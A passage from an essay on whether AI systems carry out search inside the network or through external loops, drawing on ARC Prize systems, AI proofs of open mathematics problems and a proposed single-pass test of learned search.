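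Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny recursive network, which won the first paper prize in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), has only about 7 million weights. It keeps a draft of the answer and a set of working activations, and repeatedly runs the same small stack of layers to update the activations and then the draft. It solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The loop runs on activations, with no text or code. But the network revises one draft instead of comparing several, so Sourbut would probably call each update a reaction, like a step of gradient descent. Evolutionary program synthesis, which took the second prize, fits the narrow definition of search much better because it generates many programs and keeps the ones that work.

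These systems had small budgets, and their developers built them for the ARC tests, so their scores don't show which method is best. Together they show that a system can make progress on these tasks by adapting programs, weights or activations. The claim that new tasks require a new program is true of all these systems only if "program" also includes weights and activations, and a definition that broad makes the claim of little use for explaining how the systems work.

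The strongest recent systems combine these routes. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Other developers build this approach into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes Tycho, in which a language model has a builder write an executable model of the game, tests it for errors and uses it for planning. Tycho solved all of the public demonstration games. In Retrodict, a proposed rule has to account for every recorded frame before the agent uses a move on it.

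When a network writes a search program, the search is beyond dispute because anyone can read the code. The program can also do what was hardest for learned policies, because with the right rules it can plan in a game that nobody has played before. The network supplies those rules and makes the choice to write a search program.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems that no one had solved. A skeptic would find it much harder to argue that these problems resembled something in the training data than to argue the same about a test puzzle. The published accounts differ greatly in how much they reveal about the search.

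The most detailed account comes from Anthropic. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which states where the zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers lie. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When told to try again, it directed about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros, up from 41.6 percent, lie where the hypothesis predicts, but it did not prove the hypothesis itself.

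Further copies then looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. The employee contributed little beyond encouragement. Sampling, testing and revision are all visible here, although Anthropic reports the computation only as a total of 31 million output tokens.

OpenAI worked on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that a smoothly driven fluid, starting at rest, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time according to the standard equations of fluid motion. The search had several levels:

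1. OpenAI's researchers set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some others.
2. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof.
3. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
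4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used a coding agent to collect each group's most useful findings and put them into new prompts.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 more hours to write a version that a proof checker could verify. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, and the other problems used roughly 170 billion. OpenAI doesn't say how many approaches failed.

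The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis took far fewer tokens than the Navier–Stokes work, 14 million in total. Anthropic reports little else, except that researchers later helped to improve the presentation, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the total was sampling, testing or revision. If about 10,000 agents shared the Navier–Stokes work equally, each produced some 13 million tokens, about as many as the whole search for the 3-SAT algorithm. The amount of search outside the network that a hard problem needs evidently varies a great deal.

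In other cases, people supplied part of the search. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks (Knuth, quoted in Willison 2026). The problem was to split the links of a network into closed tours that each visit every point, for every network size m. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solves Hamiltonian Cycle Problem*, Claude gave up several fruitless approaches before a pattern in its results suggested a construction. Knuth's colleague Filip Stappers tested it for odd m up to 101, and a formal proof followed. The even case was harder. According to *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026), Claude spent about four more hours on it, mostly speeding up its search instead of looking for a general rule, and the turning point came when Stappers suggested a standard solver.

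The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November was also a joint effort. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge explains that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him, with dozens of surprising steps.

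Published successes are also a selected sample. OpenAI reported solutions, costing less than $2,000 each, to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

### How new the solutions were

These problems were unsolved, but by the grades of novelty used for Sokoban, their solutions are mostly new combinations, which is not the highest grade. Claude's result on the zeros combined two lines of recent work with a paper from 2000. According to Scientific American, the Navier–Stokes proof used a method called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed. The rules of mathematics were also familiar.

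Terence Tao compared an earlier AI result to the work of a clever student "who has memorized everything for the test", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Some mathematicians had noticed that the solution was close to earlier human work. But specialists who knew the same material had failed to solve the problem, so knowing it was not enough. Someone or something still had to find the right way to combine it, and according to Chollet's argument, that part cannot be stored.

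The results also count against one argument based on amortization. Millidge thought a language model could not produce a real textbook from 2100 because its training data contain none. The data also contained no disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Either a purely amortized system can go further beyond its data than he expected, or some direct optimization took place after the system received the problem, as it clearly did in the cases with detailed accounts.

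### Which system did the searching

The mathematical cases support steps 3 and 4 quite well when those steps are applied to the whole arrangement. The arrangement adapted its computation to each problem as it arrived, and in the best-described cases this included generating candidates, testing them and discarding failures. The same models worked on many different problems, so the arrangement also fits Wentworth's definition. The cases support step 5 less well, because agents could carry out such a search even if each forward pass only used a very large stock of heuristics to supply a plausible next line.

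A rough calculation shows why the network's own proposals still matter. Picking the best of 650 ideas supplies a little over nine bits of optimization. Suppose a proof involves 100 decisions with ten options each. Finding it among all the possible combinations takes about 332 bits, and picking the best of 130 billion complete attempts would supply only 37. If outside selection worked only on finished attempts, the network's proposals would have to supply nearly all of the other 295 bits.

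But the agents did not have to finish an attempt before testing it. If they could test each decision before going on, they would need at most 1,000 tests for the whole proof, and testing could supply all 332 bits. Real proofs lie somewhere in between, since a wrong step often shows only much later. Anthropic's agents were close to the easy case, where every decision can be tested, when they produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they worked from a plan that closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof and the proof checker Lean could check their work. Anthropic reports that this took about six billion tokens. Dividing the credit for a new result between the network and the arrangement would require knowing how often a check interrupted a wrong line of thought, which none of these accounts reports.

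Even if the network supplied most of the bits, they could have come from a good representation of the problem instead of a search. The mathematical results therefore don't show whether the proposals came from heuristics or from look-ahead within a forward pass.

### Does outside search replace inner search?

Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that developers could reduce the benefit of mesa-optimization by building search into a system by hand. Their argument suggests that a network that can try out ideas in writing would gain little from learning to do so internally.

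The comparison with AlphaZero is inexact because programmers wrote its tree search, while a language model has to learn when to check a result and when to give up on an approach, and those habits are stored in its weights. With written reasoning, the network doesn't have to carry out a whole search in one pass, but it does learn to carry out any single step of one. The goal is part of the text, so changing the text can direct the same procedure at a different goal. One could fairly call the model a mesa-optimizer across passes, with an objective that it reads from its input or writes for itself.

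On the opposite reading, training on long reasoning teaches the network a general search that it can later run without writing, much as people learn to do sums in their heads. Qwen's behavior late in training gives this some support, because the scoring of attempts moved from the text into the forward passes. But only the scoring moved, and the model still wrote out its candidates one after another. Checking whether a result equals the target is a small calculation that hardly needs search.

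In Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder experiment, meaningless filler gave the model extra forward passes without any record of attempts, which is roughly what a silent search would need. Llama gained almost nothing from the filler, and Qwen stopped exploring the useful habits after similar training. So these small models did not learn to use the extra passes to search silently, though larger models might.

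ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closest to separating the two readings in a leading model. They varied how much the model reasoned and what it could keep between requests. In one setup it kept only the notes it wrote, while in the other it also kept its hidden reasoning and a compressed record of long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
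| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model still scored 96.7 percent in the second setup when reasoning was set to "none". This is some evidence for the second reading, because the score should have fallen sharply if success on new games depended on a long written search before each move.

It is far from proof, because the setting limits only deliberation before a move. The model still has a whole game of moves and a record of what happened, which it can use as a scratchpad. The runs without reasoning also cost more than those at maximum effort, about $23,500 compared with $17,300, so the model did not use less computation overall. And in the first setup, where little carried over between requests, the score fell from 62.7 to 35.2 percent. Neither reading explains why "low" did worse there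 than "none".

A cleaner test would compare a model's answers in a single forward pass before and after training on long reasoning. Each problem would have an obvious but wrong first step, and the solutions would vary in length, like the chess puzzles with mates in one to five moves. If external search replaces internal search, accuracy on the longer problems should stay roughly the same or fall after training. If the network learns to search without writing out the steps, accuracy should rise most on the longer problems, up to the limit set by the number of layers. Researchers could then patch the activations to see whether the better answers depend on stored information about later steps.
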